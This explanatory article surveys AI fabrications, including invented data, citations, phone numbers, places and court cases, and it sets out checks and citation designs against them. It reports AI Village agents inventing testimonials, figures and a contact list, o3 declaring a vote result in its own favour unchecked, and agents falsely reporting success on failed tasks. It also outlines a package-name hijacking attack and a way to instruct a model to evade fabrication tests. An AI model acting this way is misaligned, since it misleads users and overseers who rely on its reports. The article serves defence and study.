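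Repetition between agents can't explain all of these false claims. When the agents promoted a puzzle game, most began to make false claims after five to ten emails, although no misleading message from a colleague had prompted them. Haiku 4.5 claimed that major healthcare organisations were using the game. Sonnet 3.7 invented testimonials from teachers and figures for how many people played. Its only reasoning about the figures was "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance", which gives a purpose for the numbers but no source.

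GPT-5 sent seven emails with similar false claims, and Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven truthful ones. Those numbers are too small to rank the models.

A later review of the project, Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, describes a case that wasted more time. While the agents were organising an event, o3 claimed to have a list of 93 contacts. The list didn't exist, but every other agent accepted that it did, and the group lost more than eight hours.

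Summaries may make such errors more likely. The agents in AI Village shorten their notes as they work, and o3 often filled gaps with placeholder data and later treated it as real. According to Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, an agent can often catch a mistake within a session by checking its action log, but after enough summaries only the conclusion remains, and the next agent accepts it.

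Checking the original data can stop a false claim from spreading between agents. When human viewers asked the agents to hold a vote on whether o3 should stay in charge of an event, o3 announced a result in its own favour without checking the votes. Sonnet 3.7 looked at them and found that 9 of the 13 were against o3. If five agents repeat a number they got from a sixth without checking it, they add no evidence that it is correct.

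The first article reported that nobody had noticed an agent stating an intention to lie and then lying. For the later review, AI Digest searched 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found 64 cases (about 0.06%) in which an agent said it intended to fabricate information and then did so, including invented web addresses and actions. This percentage doesn't measure how often agents made false claims, because some false claims, such as those in the emails about Heifer, came with no such admission.

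Tekofsky reports that agents released later in 2025 were more truthful, and that GPT-5.2 hadn't shown o3's habit of inventing resources. The review calls AI Village's findings existence proofs, not measurements, because the project ran only one copy of each model and each copy had its own accumulated notes. The project's organisers have since told the agents not to send unsolicited emails.

### A clinical trial without patients

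A model can also produce a whole dataset. In November 2023, the eye specialists Andrea Taloni, Vincenzo Scorcia and Giuseppe Giannaccare described in *JAMA Ophthalmology* a fake clinical trial that they had made with GPT-4. Unlike the agents in AI Village, GPT-4 fabricated the data on request, but the flaws in that data can help anyone who receives a suspicious spreadsheet from a chatbot.

Pesquisa FAPESP's *Study shows potential for ChatGPT to fabricate and defraud clinical trial results* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers asked GPT-4, equipped with a tool for running code, to produce data showing different results for two kinds of cornea transplant. The model produced records for 160 men and 140 women that favoured one operation. A real trial with 77 participants had found similar results for both operations up to two years after surgery.

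*Nature* asked Jack Wilkinson and Zewen Lu of the University of Manchester to examine the data. They found patients whose recorded sex didn't match their first names, and too many ages ending in 7 or 8. In a real group of 300 patients, about 60 ages should end in one of those digits, and 100 would be very unlikely to occur by chance. Wilkinson and Lu also found no correlation between patients' eye tests before and after surgery.

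A blog post, *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn’t recognized by forensic experts?*, identifies more flaws in the dataset. No values were missing, which almost never happens in a real trial. Some operations were dated at weekends, although surgeons rarely schedule non-urgent surgery then. Many patients were exactly 17, and one measure of vision had only five different values. However, the blogger disagrees with Wilkinson and Lu about the eye tests and wouldn't expect vision before surgery to correlate strongly with vision afterwards. A pattern that looks suspicious to a statistician may look normal to someone who knows the field, so a forensic check needs both kinds of expertise.

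*Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model* (Taloni, Coco and colleagues, 2025) then tested whether a model could avoid these flaws. GPT-4o produced 12 datasets for three fictional studies, and 304 statistical tests on them found 103 signs of fabrication (33.9%). All 12 datasets had weekend visits and mismatched names, and 9 had errors in the patients' ages.

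The researchers then built a custom version of the chatbot with detailed instructions for avoiding such signs. Only 14 of the 304 tests (4.6%) run on its 12 datasets found a sign, and four of the datasets passed as authentic. The tests therefore work best on data from a model that hasn't been instructed to evade them. An ordinary chatbot that invents spreadsheet rows probably hasn't been, but someone committing fraud can read the same list of flaws and write instructions to avoid them.

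Invented data is also harder to detect when a model can base it on published summary statistics. *Large language models generating synthetic clinical datasets* (2025) compared data generated by GPT-4o with VitalDB, a database of real surgical patients. When the researchers gave the model summary statistics from VitalDB, the generated data closely resembled the real data. A dataset that matches published averages may therefore have been generated from them.

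Evidence from outside the file is harder to fake. A real trial normally has an entry in a public registry, approval from an ethics board and patient records at a hospital. According to the blog post, the GPT-4 trial would have had no registry entry and no backup of the data.

### The GRIM test

A chatbot usually gives an average without the data behind it. The GRIM test (granularity-related inconsistency of means) can sometimes show that such an average is impossible. The test relies on the fact that whole numbers add up to a whole number.

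Suppose a model reports that 28 people rated a road's safety on a scale from 1 to 7, and that the average was 5.19. If each person gave one whole-number answer, the total must have been close to 5.19 × 28 = 145.32. It can't have been exactly that, so a checker tries the whole numbers on either side:

- 145 / 28 = 5.18
- 146 / 28 = 5.21

No total gives an average of 5.19, so at least one of the reported numbers is wrong.

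The same reasoning applies to percentages, which probably appear in chatbot output more often than averages. A claim that 38% of 12 fatal crashes happened at junctions must be false, because 4 out of 12 is 33% and 5 out of 12 is 42%.

*The GRIM Test* (Brown and Heathers, 2017) applied the method to 260 recent psychology articles. Only 71 articles contained averages that the method could test, and 36 of those articles had at least one inconsistent average, including 16 that had several. The articles came out years before ChatGPT, so a failed test is evidence of an error but not of AI use or fraud.

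The test gets weaker as the number of answers grows. With two decimal places, an average has 100 possible endings, from .00 to .99. With 28 answers, only 28 of those endings can occur, so the test would catch about 72% of averages that someone made up at random. With 80 answers it would catch about 20%, and with 100 or more it would catch none, so it is no help with a percentage from a survey of thousands of people.

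An average can also fail for innocent reasons. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026), a commentary that hasn't been through peer review, stresses that the observations must be whole numbers and that the checker must know the sample size. The example above shows why:

- **A missing answer.** If one of the 28 people skipped the question, the average covers 27 answers. A total of 140 then gives 140 / 27 = 5.19, which is possible.
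- **Several questions.** If each person's score is the average of four questions, there are 112 answers. A total of 581 gives 581 / 112 = 5.19, which is also possible.
- **Rounding.** A total of 17 from 8 people gives exactly 2.125. Some programs report this as 2.13 and others as 2.12, so a checker should accept both.

*The GRIMMER test* extends the method to standard deviations, which measure how far the answers spread around the average. For example, four whole-number answers with an average of 2.5 can have a standard deviation of 0.58 (2, 2, 3 and 3) or 1.00 (1, 3, 3 and 3), but nothing in between, so a reported value of 0.80 is impossible. This test also works best for small samples. According to the paper, a failure may come from a typing or rounding error.

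Neither test can confirm that a statistic is real. If a model invents 28 answers and then calculates their average correctly, the average will pass.

### Connecting a model to a statistical database

Developers can have software fetch numbers from official sources instead of checking them afterwards. This is a form of grounding. An early example is DataGemma, which Google released in September 2024. It connects models to Data Commons, a Google project that combines public statistics from the United Nations, census offices and other organisations. In *Knowing When to Ask*, Radhakrishnan, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested two ways to connect models to this data.

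In retrieval-interleaved generation, the model writes its answer as usual but adds a plain-language question next to each number:

1. The model writes, for example, that renewables supply a certain share of the world's energy, and adds a question asking for that share in a given year.
2. Software breaks the question into a statistic, a place and other details, then matches these to codes in the database.
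3. The software looks up the official value and displays it next to the model's number, with its source.

In retrieval-augmented generation, one model turns the user's request into several simpler questions, and software fetches the matching tables from Data Commons. A second model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, then writes an answer with those tables in its prompt.

The team wrote 101 test questions. The table shows how often the numbers were right with the first method when the database returned a value.

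| | Smaller model (7 billion parameters) | Larger model (27 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Values returned | 366 | 114 |
| Model's own number was right | 4.9% | 16.7% |
| Database's number was right | 57.7% | 58.8% |
| Both were wrong | 32.5% | 27.2% |

The database was far more accurate than the models' memory, but it still gave the wrong number about 40% of the time. In these cases, the software had usually fetched a related figure instead of the one the answer needed, often because the database didn't have the right one. This is the same mistake as confusing crashes with injuries, except that the wrong figure comes with an official source.

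*Data Commons* (2023), an earlier paper about the database, explains why the matching is difficult. As a single table, the database would have more than 160,000 columns, too many to list in a model's instructions. Many questions are also about broad topics that several columns cover, so there may be no single correct match.

The second method scored much better. Evaluators found that about 99% of the numbers in its answers matched the table that the software had fetched. This shows that Gemini copied numbers correctly, but it doesn't show whether the table answered the question. Only 72% to 76% of the conclusions drawn from the numbers were accurate. The rest were wrong, such as a list of the top five countries with one missing, or went beyond the data. In one case, the model inferred from a median age of 35 that many young professionals and families lived in a place.

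Without the tables, Gemini 1.5 Pro made only 28 statistical claims across all 101 questions, and 39% of them were accurate. The tables therefore increased both the number of claims and the share that were accurate.

The biggest weakness of both methods was that they often found nothing. The second method used statistics from the database in only 24% to 29% of its answers. For the first, Radhakrishnan and colleagues write that the database had answers to 23% to 24% of the models' questions, but this doesn't match their own counts. The database returned 366 values for the smaller model's 793 questions (46%) and 114 for the larger model's 407 (28%). The test was also small, and the team did most of the evaluation itself. The results are for models from 2024 and don't show how accurate current products are.

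Coverage also varies by place. Data Commons had far more statistics for the United States than for other countries, and few for regions or districts elsewhere. It probably had nothing on bicycle crashes at junctions in Ghent. With the first method, the user would then presumably see only the model's own number, so the display has to make clear that no official figure supports it.

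## Where can these fabrications endanger people?

Law has the longest record of harm from invented references, with more than 2,000 court decisions on the subject. In medicine, researchers have measured how often references fail, but not how often this harms patients. The records differ partly because opposing lawyers have a strong reason to look up the cases in a brief, and a judge then writes down the result. Nobody does this for an answer that a patient reads at home, so a lack of known cases doesn't mean the risk is small.

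### Medical answers

Patients and doctors may act on a chatbot's medical advice because it comes with references. When Rao and colleagues asked three models with web search expert-written questions, answers about healthcare and medicine had one of the highest rates of dead links. The last column of the table gives the estimated number of dead links per medical question.

| Model | Medical addresses that did not resolve | Addresses per question, all fields | Dead addresses per medical question |
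|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4% | 28.3 | about 5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 7.1% | 46.4 | about 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.3% | 10.7 | fewer than 1 |

These estimates are rough because they assume that medical questions produce as many addresses as other questions do, and because a reader wouldn't see every address in the search tools' records.

A dead link in a medical answer can harm patients indirectly, for example by preventing them from finding out that a dose was for adults only. If the page once existed, the publisher may have withdrawn it because the advice had changed, so it is worth looking for newer guidance as well as an archived copy.

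A working link can falsely reassure readers when the source doesn't support the claim. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, tested seven models on 800 common medical questions and compared 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Between 50% and 90% of the answers weren't fully supported by their sources, and some sources contradicted them. GPT-4o with web search did better, but about 30% of its statements had no support and nearly half of its answers weren't fully supported. Doctors who independently assessed the results broadly agreed with these findings.

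The two figures for GPT-4o suggest that its unsupported statements are concentrated in some answers. If each statement independently had a 30% chance of lacking support, an answer with five statements would be fully supported only 17% of the time (0.7⁵). The actual share of fully supported answers was slightly more than half. Unless most answers were very short, some must have had a much higher share of unsupported statements than others, so a patient who finds one has good reason to doubt the rest of that answer. But an unsupported statement can still be true, and the study doesn't report how much of the medical advice was wrong.

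Rao and colleagues found invented links in search-equipped systems. This counts against the conclusion they attribute to Wu and colleagues, that models with retrieval avoid invented links, although the search-equipped systems were answering general research questions, not medical ones.

Specialised tools may fabricate fewer references. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, checked all 4,979 citations that OpenEvidence, a search-based tool for clinicians, gave for 150 prompts. They found no confirmed fabrications. They didn't test whether the references supported the tool's clinical claims. References that didn't support the claims were the more common failure in the study by Wu and colleagues.

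A reference can also be real and support the statement but still be wrong for the patient. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, treats this as a separate question that depends on the study's design, age and population. A trial in healthy adults may fully support a sentence about a drug's safety but be a poor guide for someone with kidney disease.

None of these researchers followed patients, so their results don't show that an invented reference has injured anyone. Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI research, warns that hallucinations may mislead many patients, but this warning isn't based on a count of cases. Rao and colleagues list medical misinformation among the real harms of invented citations. In their example, Perplexity fabricated reviews and attributed them to named doctors. This could damage the doctors' reputations, but Rao and colleagues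 don't mention an injured patient. The invented references in medical journals could affect patients more slowly, through the literature reviews that guide their care.

### Helplines, phone numbers and warnings

Someone in an emergency has little time to notice that a phone number is wrong. Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis* describes a 2025 study of 29 apps that advertise mental health support. The researchers sent each app messages that indicated a growing risk of suicide. No app met their criteria for an adequate response. Most gave emergency numbers for the United States, and even when the researchers supplied a location, only slightly more than half gave the right number.

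According to the psychology news site PsyPost, a study led by a RAND researcher found that ChatGPT consistently gave an outdated hotline number instead of 988, the current US crisis line.

The reported errors in both studies were real phone numbers from the wrong country or period, not invented ones. That makes no difference to a caller who reaches nobody, but it means developers could fix many of these errors by maintaining a list of numbers for each country. The researchers simulated the requests, so the studies show that the apps can fail in a crisis but not that a real person went without help.

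A wrong phone number may belong to a real person. OECD's *Meta AI Chatbot on WhatsApp Leaks Private Phone Number in Privacy Breach* (2025) describes a British case in which the assistant gave a private individual's number to a user who had asked for a train company's contact details. Gizmodo (2026), summarising an article by MIT Technology Review, reports that a software developer in Israel began receiving customer service calls because Gemini was giving out his number. It isn't clear whether the models made up these numbers or repeated them from their training data. Either way, the error also affects someone who never used the chatbot.

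Errors like these can also reach official warnings, as the National Weather Service's map with invented towns showed. The same mistake on an evacuation map could send people towards a shelter that doesn't exist, and they might not have time to reach another.

### Travellers looking for places that don't exist

In July 2025, the Australian company Tasmania Tours published an AI-generated article on its website recommending "Weldborough Hot Springs". Weldborough is a real village in a remote part of north-eastern Tasmania, but it has no hot springs. Ralphs (2026) interviewed Kristy Probert, who owns the local hotel, in *AI on Australian travel company website sends tourists to nonexistent hot springs*. Probert began receiving calls about the springs in September. She later received about five calls a day, and at least two or three people turned up at the hotel looking for the springs. The local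 river is so cold that the prospectors who work in it wear wetsuits.

Saueurs (2026) reports in *How an AI-generated travel website sent tourists to a non-existent hot spring* that one group of 24 drivers from the mainland made a detour to the village. The company's owner said an outside marketing firm had used AI, and the article went online without his usual review while he was abroad.

Many of these travellers may never have used a chatbot. They read about the false springs on a real tour operator's website, which listed them beside Tasmania's real Hastings Caves and Thermal Springs. The link worked, and a search for the name would have found the article. Anyone checking an unfamiliar place therefore needs a source independent of the article, such as a gazetteer, the local council or a phone call to the nearest hotel.

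Saueurs also recounts two cases that the BBC reported. Two tourists in Peru paid about €140 to reach a rural road on their way to the "Sacred Canyon of Humantay", which doesn't exist. A local guide overheard their plans and stopped them from going further. In Japan, two people who had planned a sunset hike with ChatGPT were stuck on top of a mountain in the dark because the last ropeway had gone. The mountain and ropeway were real in that case, and only the operating hours were wrong.

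The documented harm is mostly wasted time and money, plus one night-time stranding, but the fear is that somebody will die. Anne Hardy, a tourism researcher at Southern Cross University, told Ralphs that she had seen AI tools give the wrong length, difficulty or weather for day walks, and that this could be extremely dangerous in parts of Tasmania without services or phone coverage. She also said research suggests that 90% of AI-generated itineraries contain mistakes. The article doesn't identify the research or say whether the mistakes were as minor as a wrong café opening time or as serious as a missing mountain pass, so the figure is little help in judging danger.

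### Invented cases in court

The best-known early case is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which lawyers filed a brief with case citations that ChatGPT had made up. In June 2023, a New York federal court imposed a $5,000 penalty. The case's entry in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database run by the researcher and law lecturer Damien Charlotin, lists ten items of fabricated case law.

Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 decisions in the database in late December 2025. Charlotin listed 1,398 by early May 2026. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, found 2,184 in the version updated on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 from the United States. The total tripled in under ten months, growing by about five decisions a day both before and after early May.

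The database's 2,184 entries include warnings and some decisions in which nobody confirmed the use of AI, so not all are sanctions against lawyers. Of the US entries, 885 involve people who represented themselves and 587 involve lawyers. Vaquill counted 116 of the lawyer entries as professional sanctions. It counted 158 with a monetary figure above $1, with a median of $3,000 and a maximum of $110,204.38, in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. The totals can't show how often AI-assisted filings contain invented cases, because nobody knows how many filings are AI-assisted or how many fakes went unnoticed.

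A lawyer's fabricated citations can hurt the client more than the lawyer. In the trademark case *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, the defendant's lawyer filed a brief in which 14 of the 60 cited cases didn't exist. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes what followed. When the court asked him to explain, his response contained another false citation, and he then submitted a proposed reply brief with another invented case. In February 2026, the judge entered a default judgment, so the client lost without a ruling on its arguments. In October, the judge also awarded $38,877.59 in fees and costs to the lawyer who had reported the false citations.

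People without lawyers can lose part of a case too. In April 2026, the Iowa Court of Appeals treated issues as waived because a self-represented litigant hadn't supplied valid authority for them. Charlotin's entry lists two invented cases and one misrepresented one. Self-represented litigants may not know how to look up a case or may lack access to a legal database, which makes a chatbot more attractive and its answers harder to check.

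The most serious errors are those that reach a ruling, because a judge's or arbitrator's decision binds people who had no part in writing it. Charlotin lists several from spring 2026:

- The Supreme Court of Georgia vacated a trial court's order in *Payne v. State*, a criminal case, and sent the case back. The entry names both the prosecutor and the judge as users of AI, and lists two invented and two misrepresented cases.
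- A Québec court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that didn't exist.
- India's Supreme Court ordered an affidavit listing disputed citations in an insolvency tribunal's order. A lawyer had alleged that most of the judgments it cited couldn't be verified. In early May this was still an allegation.

Removing a false citation isn't always enough. In *Couvrette*, a lawyer deleted the invented cases but kept the statements of law they were supposed to support. The court decided that this didn't correct the error and called it a cover-up. Outside court, too, a writer who discovers that a reference is invented has to find other evidence for the sentence it supported or delete that sentence.

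Specialised legal tools reduce the risk but don't remove it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research systems with retrieval. Rao and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Matthew Dahl and colleagues that found rates of 58% to 88% for general models on legal questions. The tests differed and the models are old, so it's uncertain how much the specialised tools reduce the risk.

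The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that Charlotin's data suggests specialised tools are more reliable. The database can't establish that, because it doesn't record how many filings each tool helped to produce. It also contains counterexamples, such as a New York case from April 2026 in which the lawyer had used a LexisNexis product and the brief contained seven invented cases. The penalty was $2,500.

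### Names that an attacker can register

An invented link normally leads nowhere unless somebody buys the address. Suppose a chatbot tells people in Ghent to renew their parking permits on a website whose domain nobody owns. An attacker who notices can register the domain cheaply and put up a page that asks for card details. The link now opens, and the page matches the chatbot's description. The link test described earlier couldn't classify the address while no server existed, but it now labels the address live.

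An attacker can do this only if the model invents the domain. If the model invents a page on the city's real website, only the people who run that website can publish there. The 3% to 13% of links that Rao and colleagues classed as invented include both kinds, so that range is only a rough upper limit on the share that an attacker could register.

Software packages offer a similar opportunity. A package is a ready-made piece of code that programmers download by name from a public registry, where almost anyone can publish. The attack works as follows:

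1. The attacker asks models ordinary programming questions and notes any recommended packages that don't exist.
2. The attacker keeps the names that come up repeatedly.
3. The attacker publishes a package with harmful code under one of those names.
4. A developer follows the same recommendation and installs the package. Its code can then read files or passwords to which the developer has access.

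The attack depends on repetition, because a name that a model invents only once is worthless to the attacker. Even a low rate may be enough, though. Suppose a model recommends the same nonexistent package in one of every 1,000 answers to a common question, and developers ask that question 50,000 times a month. That makes 50 recommendations. If one in ten leads to an installation, the attacker reaches five computers a month, and one of them might belong to a company with thousands of customers. (These numbers are invented.)

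A developer needs evidence that somebody else relied on a package before the chatbot mentioned it, such as a link from a well-known project's documentation or several years of releases by a known author. Asking the model again is a poor defence because the dangerous package names are the ones it repeats. Finding the package in the registry doesn't help either, since the attacker put it there. A package first published last week is suspicious even if its description fits perfectly. Download counts are weaker evidence because attackers can inflate them.

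Companies can go further and let developers install only packages from an approved list. This resembles the remedy in Chethan's simulated factory, where a list of valid station codes stopped the model from inventing them. However, somebody has to review new packages, which takes time and can tempt developers to bypass the list. For additional protection, companies can install unfamiliar code in a sandbox with no passwords or access to the company's network.

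These restrictions matter more when a coding agent installs packages. A developer might hesitate at a strange package name, but an agent can recommend the package, install it and run it before anyone sees the name. For websites, the simplest defence is to contact a bank or public office through a saved address or a phone number on an official letter, and never to enter a password on a page that a chatbot linked to.

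### When an agent reports work it didn't do

People who supervise AI agents often see only the agents' final reports. If an agent falsely reports that a backup finished or a customer received a refund, the supervisor moves on, and the problem grows until somebody else discovers it.

In Advani's customer-service simulations, agents claimed success in 616 tasks they had failed. If they also claimed success in all 8,146 tasks they completed, a supervisor would receive 8,762 reports of success, and 7% of them would be wrong. The customer's record is wrong in all of those 616 cases, whether or not the agent invented an action.

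Spot checks can miss a 7% error rate. If 7% of all reports are wrong and a supervisor opens 20 at random, the chance of finding no problem is about 23% (0.93²⁰). With 60 reports, it falls to about 1%. A small sample with no errors is therefore weak evidence that an agent is safe to leave unsupervised, though a small sample can be enough to show that it is unreliable.

The documented losses from false reports are modest so far. In AI Village, a group of agents lost more than eight hours because of an invented contact list. The Straits Times describes a Louisiana court case from May 2026 in which a lawyer was held responsible for the same mistake. A law clerk found fabricated quotes in the first draft of a brief that the lawyer had written with Claude. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. The judge found seven quotes that either didn't appear in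 the cited rulings or misrepresented them, fined the lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course.

The lawyer in *Flycatcher* also relied on a model to check a model's work, putting his brief through three rounds of AI review without checking the citations himself. A version "corrected" by the same kind of system still needs to be verified. A more serious harm, still hypothetical, would be a hospital's agent reporting that it has told a patient about an urgent test result when it hasn't.

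### Can't readers check for themselves?

Chatbots usually warn that they make mistakes, and many give links so that readers can check. An adult who ignores both arguably shouldn't blame the model. Judge Scott Schlegel, who serves on an American Bar Association task force on AI, takes this view of lawyers, telling AFP, "do your job and read the cases".

He is right about lawyers, who are paid to read the cases, have access to them and sign the filing. But the court decisions show that even lawyers don't always check. National Law Review's *Don't Let Your Lawyer's AI Problem Become Yours* describes a federal prosecutor with thirty years of experience who resigned in March 2026 after filing a brief with fabricated quotations. If some professionals don't look up a quotation when their careers are at risk, many readers with less at stake probably don't either.

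Doctors often check a language model's answers in ways that wouldn't reveal an invented reference. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, a qualitative study of physicians in the United States and the Netherlands, doctors described relying on their own knowledge and gut feeling, rereading the answer or asking the model further questions. Some looked at the references, which gave them a sense of security. Gut feeling can help doctors spot a strange diagnosis, but it is a poor way to spot an invented reference with a plausible title and a respected journal. Checking such a reference requires opening it, not just recognising the source's name.

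*Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt* compares automated checks with a manual method that the researchers designed. They concede that patients and clinicians are unlikely to use the manual method routinely. Similarly, about three-quarters of the peer reviewers surveyed by Xu and colleagues said they don't check references thoroughly.

All of this evidence about how often readers open the links is indirect. Doctors may describe their own habits too favorably, and court decisions mostly record failures. The Ahrefs finding that AI assistants supply about 0.25% of a website's traffic is also inconclusive, because that share depends on how many people use assistants as well as how many of them click.

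Readers who want to check a model's output may be unable to. A cited article may be behind a paywall, or a patient may not read the language or understand the statistics. A hiker without phone coverage can't look up a path, and someone in a mental health crisis shouldn't have to research helplines. The argument that readers can check for themselves therefore applies less to the people an error could hurt most than to a lawyer at a desk.

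### How much checking is enough?

Nobody can check everything, so it makes sense to focus on items where an error would do the most harm. A check is worthwhile if the effort it takes, *c*, is less than *p × L*, where *p* is the chance that the item is false and the check would catch it, and *L* is the loss if nobody notices in time.

For example, a two-minute search for a case takes about $10 of a lawyer's time at $300 an hour. If citing an invented case would lead to a $3,000 penalty, the search pays for itself when more than one case in 300 is invented (10 / 3,000). Published rates of invented cases for legal tools are far higher. The calculation also leaves out the harm to the client, who might lose the case, so the lawyer should read the decision as well as confirm that it exists.

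*L* depends heavily on when somebody discovers the error. A false reference in a first draft does almost no harm if an editor finds it the following week. A wrong ropeway timetable does little harm if someone notices the mistake at breakfast, but a great deal if they notice it at sunset. The check therefore has to happen while a correction would still help.

| What the chatbot or agent supplied | Last useful moment to check | Sensible check |
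|---|---|---|
| A reference in a draft report | Before publication | Find the source and read the relevant passage |
| A case in a court filing | Before filing | Read the decision in a legal database |
| A remote walk or the last ride down | Before leaving phone coverage | Consult the park authority or operator directly |
| A drug dose | Before the first dose | Ask a pharmacist or doctor |
| A package to install | Before installation | Confirm its history through an independent source |
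| A payment or deletion by an agent | Before the agent carries it out | Compare the exact amount or files with the request, then approve it |
| A crisis line | Before any crisis | Save the number from an official source |

Checking an agent's report afterwards is enough if the action is reversible, such as adding a calendar entry. For a payment to a stranger or a deletion without a backup, a later check can only reveal the loss, so the supervisor has to approve the action beforehand. In an emergency there is no time to verify what a chatbot says, so the safest course is to call the local emergency number without consulting one.

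## Can a system be built so that it does not present them?

A developer can prevent most invented links by never letting the model write a web address. The model writes only the number of a source, and ordinary software inserts the address that a search tool returned. A similar rule can stop a chat product from displaying files and maps that don't exist. Neither rule ensures that a real source supports the claim next to it.

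### Letting software write the address

OpenAI's *Citation formatting*, a guide for developers, recommends a version of this design for links. It works as follows:

1. A search tool finds some pages, and software stores each page's address under a short ID.
2. The software gives the model the text of the pages, labelled with the IDs.
3. The model writes its answer and puts an ID after each claim that a page supports.
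4. The software looks up each ID in its stored list.
5. If the ID is there, the software replaces it with a link to the stored address. If it isn't, the reader gets no link.

Suppose the chatbot in the Ghent example retrieved five pages, numbered 1 to 5, and then wrote four sentences with citations.

| Sentence in the draft | Source cited | In the stored list? | What the reader gets |
|---|---|---|---|
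| Ghent recorded 1,000 bicycle crashes | 2 | Yes | A link to a page with that figure |
| 38% of them happened at junctions | 7 | No | No link |
| The city will redesign ten junctions | 4 | Yes | A link to a page that the city has since deleted |
| Crashes have fallen since 2020 | 3 | Yes | A link to a page about car crashes |

The software has no seventh address, so it can't display a link for the second sentence. But if it deletes only the citation number, the reader still sees the 38% with no warning that the source was missing. It is safer to label the sentence as unsourced, or to tell the model to find support in the five pages or drop the claim.

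This design can still present dead links and unsupported citations. A search tool can return a page from an outdated index, so the software also needs to test whether each link works. OpenAI's search tool can be set to use only cached or indexed results, in which case nothing fetches the live page during the session. The citation to the page about car crashes is unsupported, and a check has to compare the page with the claim to detect that.

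The lookup also misses a wrong number if that number is in the list. If the model should cite source 3 but writes 4, the reader gets a real link to the wrong page. With long random IDs, the lookup would catch more of these errors, because an ID with one wrong character would rarely match another source. However, OpenAI warns that unfamiliar citation formats cause more errors, especially when the model can do little reasoning.

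Finally, the software has to remove or check any address that the model writes directly into its answer. Otherwise an invented link can appear beside the verified ones.

### Evidence from products

*The Evolution of Support* (2026), by engineers at the review website Yelp, reports that language models invented hyperlinks "frequently". Software now checks that every link in an answer from Yelp's customer support chatbot comes from one of the support articles retrieved for that question.

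Yelp gives no error rates from before or after the change, so its account shows that the problem occurs in a real product but not how well the check works. The new chatbot resolved twice as many queries as the old one, but the link check probably explains little of the gain, because the old chatbot matched queries to fixed phrases.

The chatbot's search also limits the check. It retrieves at most five of about 370 articles, and its recall on Yelp's test questions was about 94%. If each question had one right article, the search would miss it about 6% of the time. In those cases, the check could block an invented link but couldn't supply the right one.

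In 2024, Nieman Lab, a publication about journalism, asked ChatGPT for links to well-known investigations by ten news organisations, using GPT-4o for most of the tests. When ChatGPT browsed the web, it sometimes put the name of a website in parentheses with a link to the page. These links were much more accurate than the other links in its answers, but some of them were also invented.

Links broke most often when the reporter asked for the original version of a story that ChatGPT had already identified. For an investigation in *The Atlantic*, ChatGPT gave an address with the right section, year and month but the wrong ending, `books3-dataset-ai-copyright-infringement/675324`. The address of one of the real articles ended in `books3-database-generative-ai-training-copyright-infringement/675363`. If the model had copied the address from a search result, it would not have had to generate the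 ending itself.

Nieman Lab gives no rates and says its tests weren't a full audit. OpenAI declined to explain how ChatGPT produced either kind of link, so the comparison suggests that tying links to retrieval helps but doesn't test the design itself.

Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's deep research agent may have had a low rate of invented links (3.5%) because it gave only addresses it had visited, though they couldn't inspect the product. A strict version of that rule would produce no invented links, so either the agent's rule had gaps, or it had no such rule, or the archive test misclassified some real pages.

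### How providers return citations now

The current developer documentation from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic describes citations as data that comes with the answer, in a form other software can check.

| Provider and feature | What comes with the answer |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, web search | Each cited page's address, title and position in the answer, with an optional list of all the pages consulted |
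| Google, Gemini with search | A numbered list of sources, and the source numbers for each stretch of the answer |
| xAI, web search | Each source's address, label and position in the answer |
| Anthropic, supplied documents | The cited passage, the document's number and the location of the passage |

Anthropic's version also prevents invented quotations. According to Anthropic's *Citations*, software splits the developer's documents into sentences, the model refers to those sentences in a standard format, and the software replaces each reference with the quoted text and its location. The quotation is therefore copied from the source rather than generated by the model. Willison credits an earlier version of this idea to Matt Yeung, who called it Deterministic Quoting.

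Anthropic says that these citations are "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents". This means that each cited passage exists, but it doesn't ensure that the passage is relevant or that every claim has a citation. If a developer asks for only JSON, a format that programs can read, the request succeeds but the answer may contain few or no citations.

Citations can also be lost before they reach the reader. In the forum thread *Web Search API*, a developer found an internal ID, `turn0search0`, in the text of an answer but no matching citation in the data. The developer blamed a setting that forced the answer into a fixed structure. The page may have been real, but the reader had no way to open it.

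Software that checks only the citation data can miss other links. For example, xAI's model may put an image's address directly into its text instead of using a numbered citation, so the software also has to compare that address with the search results.

OpenAI lets developers restrict searches to up to 100 chosen domains. A medical chatbot could search only health agencies and clinical trial registries. This would also exclude a domain that an attacker had just registered, but the chatbot would miss good sources elsewhere.

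### Citing while writing or afterwards

A system can have the model cite each claim as it writes, or let it finish a draft and then look for sources. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches, mostly with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model.

The fairest comparison is between the two versions that used ordinary retrieval. In the table, "correctness" combines precision and recall, as an F1 score does, and "coverage" is the share of expected sources that appeared in the answer.

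| Test | Correctness, while writing / afterwards | Coverage, while writing / afterwards | Seconds per item, while writing / afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE (general questions) | 32% / 34% | 34% / 62% | 6.5 / 9.1 |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 17% / 9% | 58% / 78% | 5.5 / 5.8 |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 28% / 27% | 80% / 81% | 4.1 / 10.1 |
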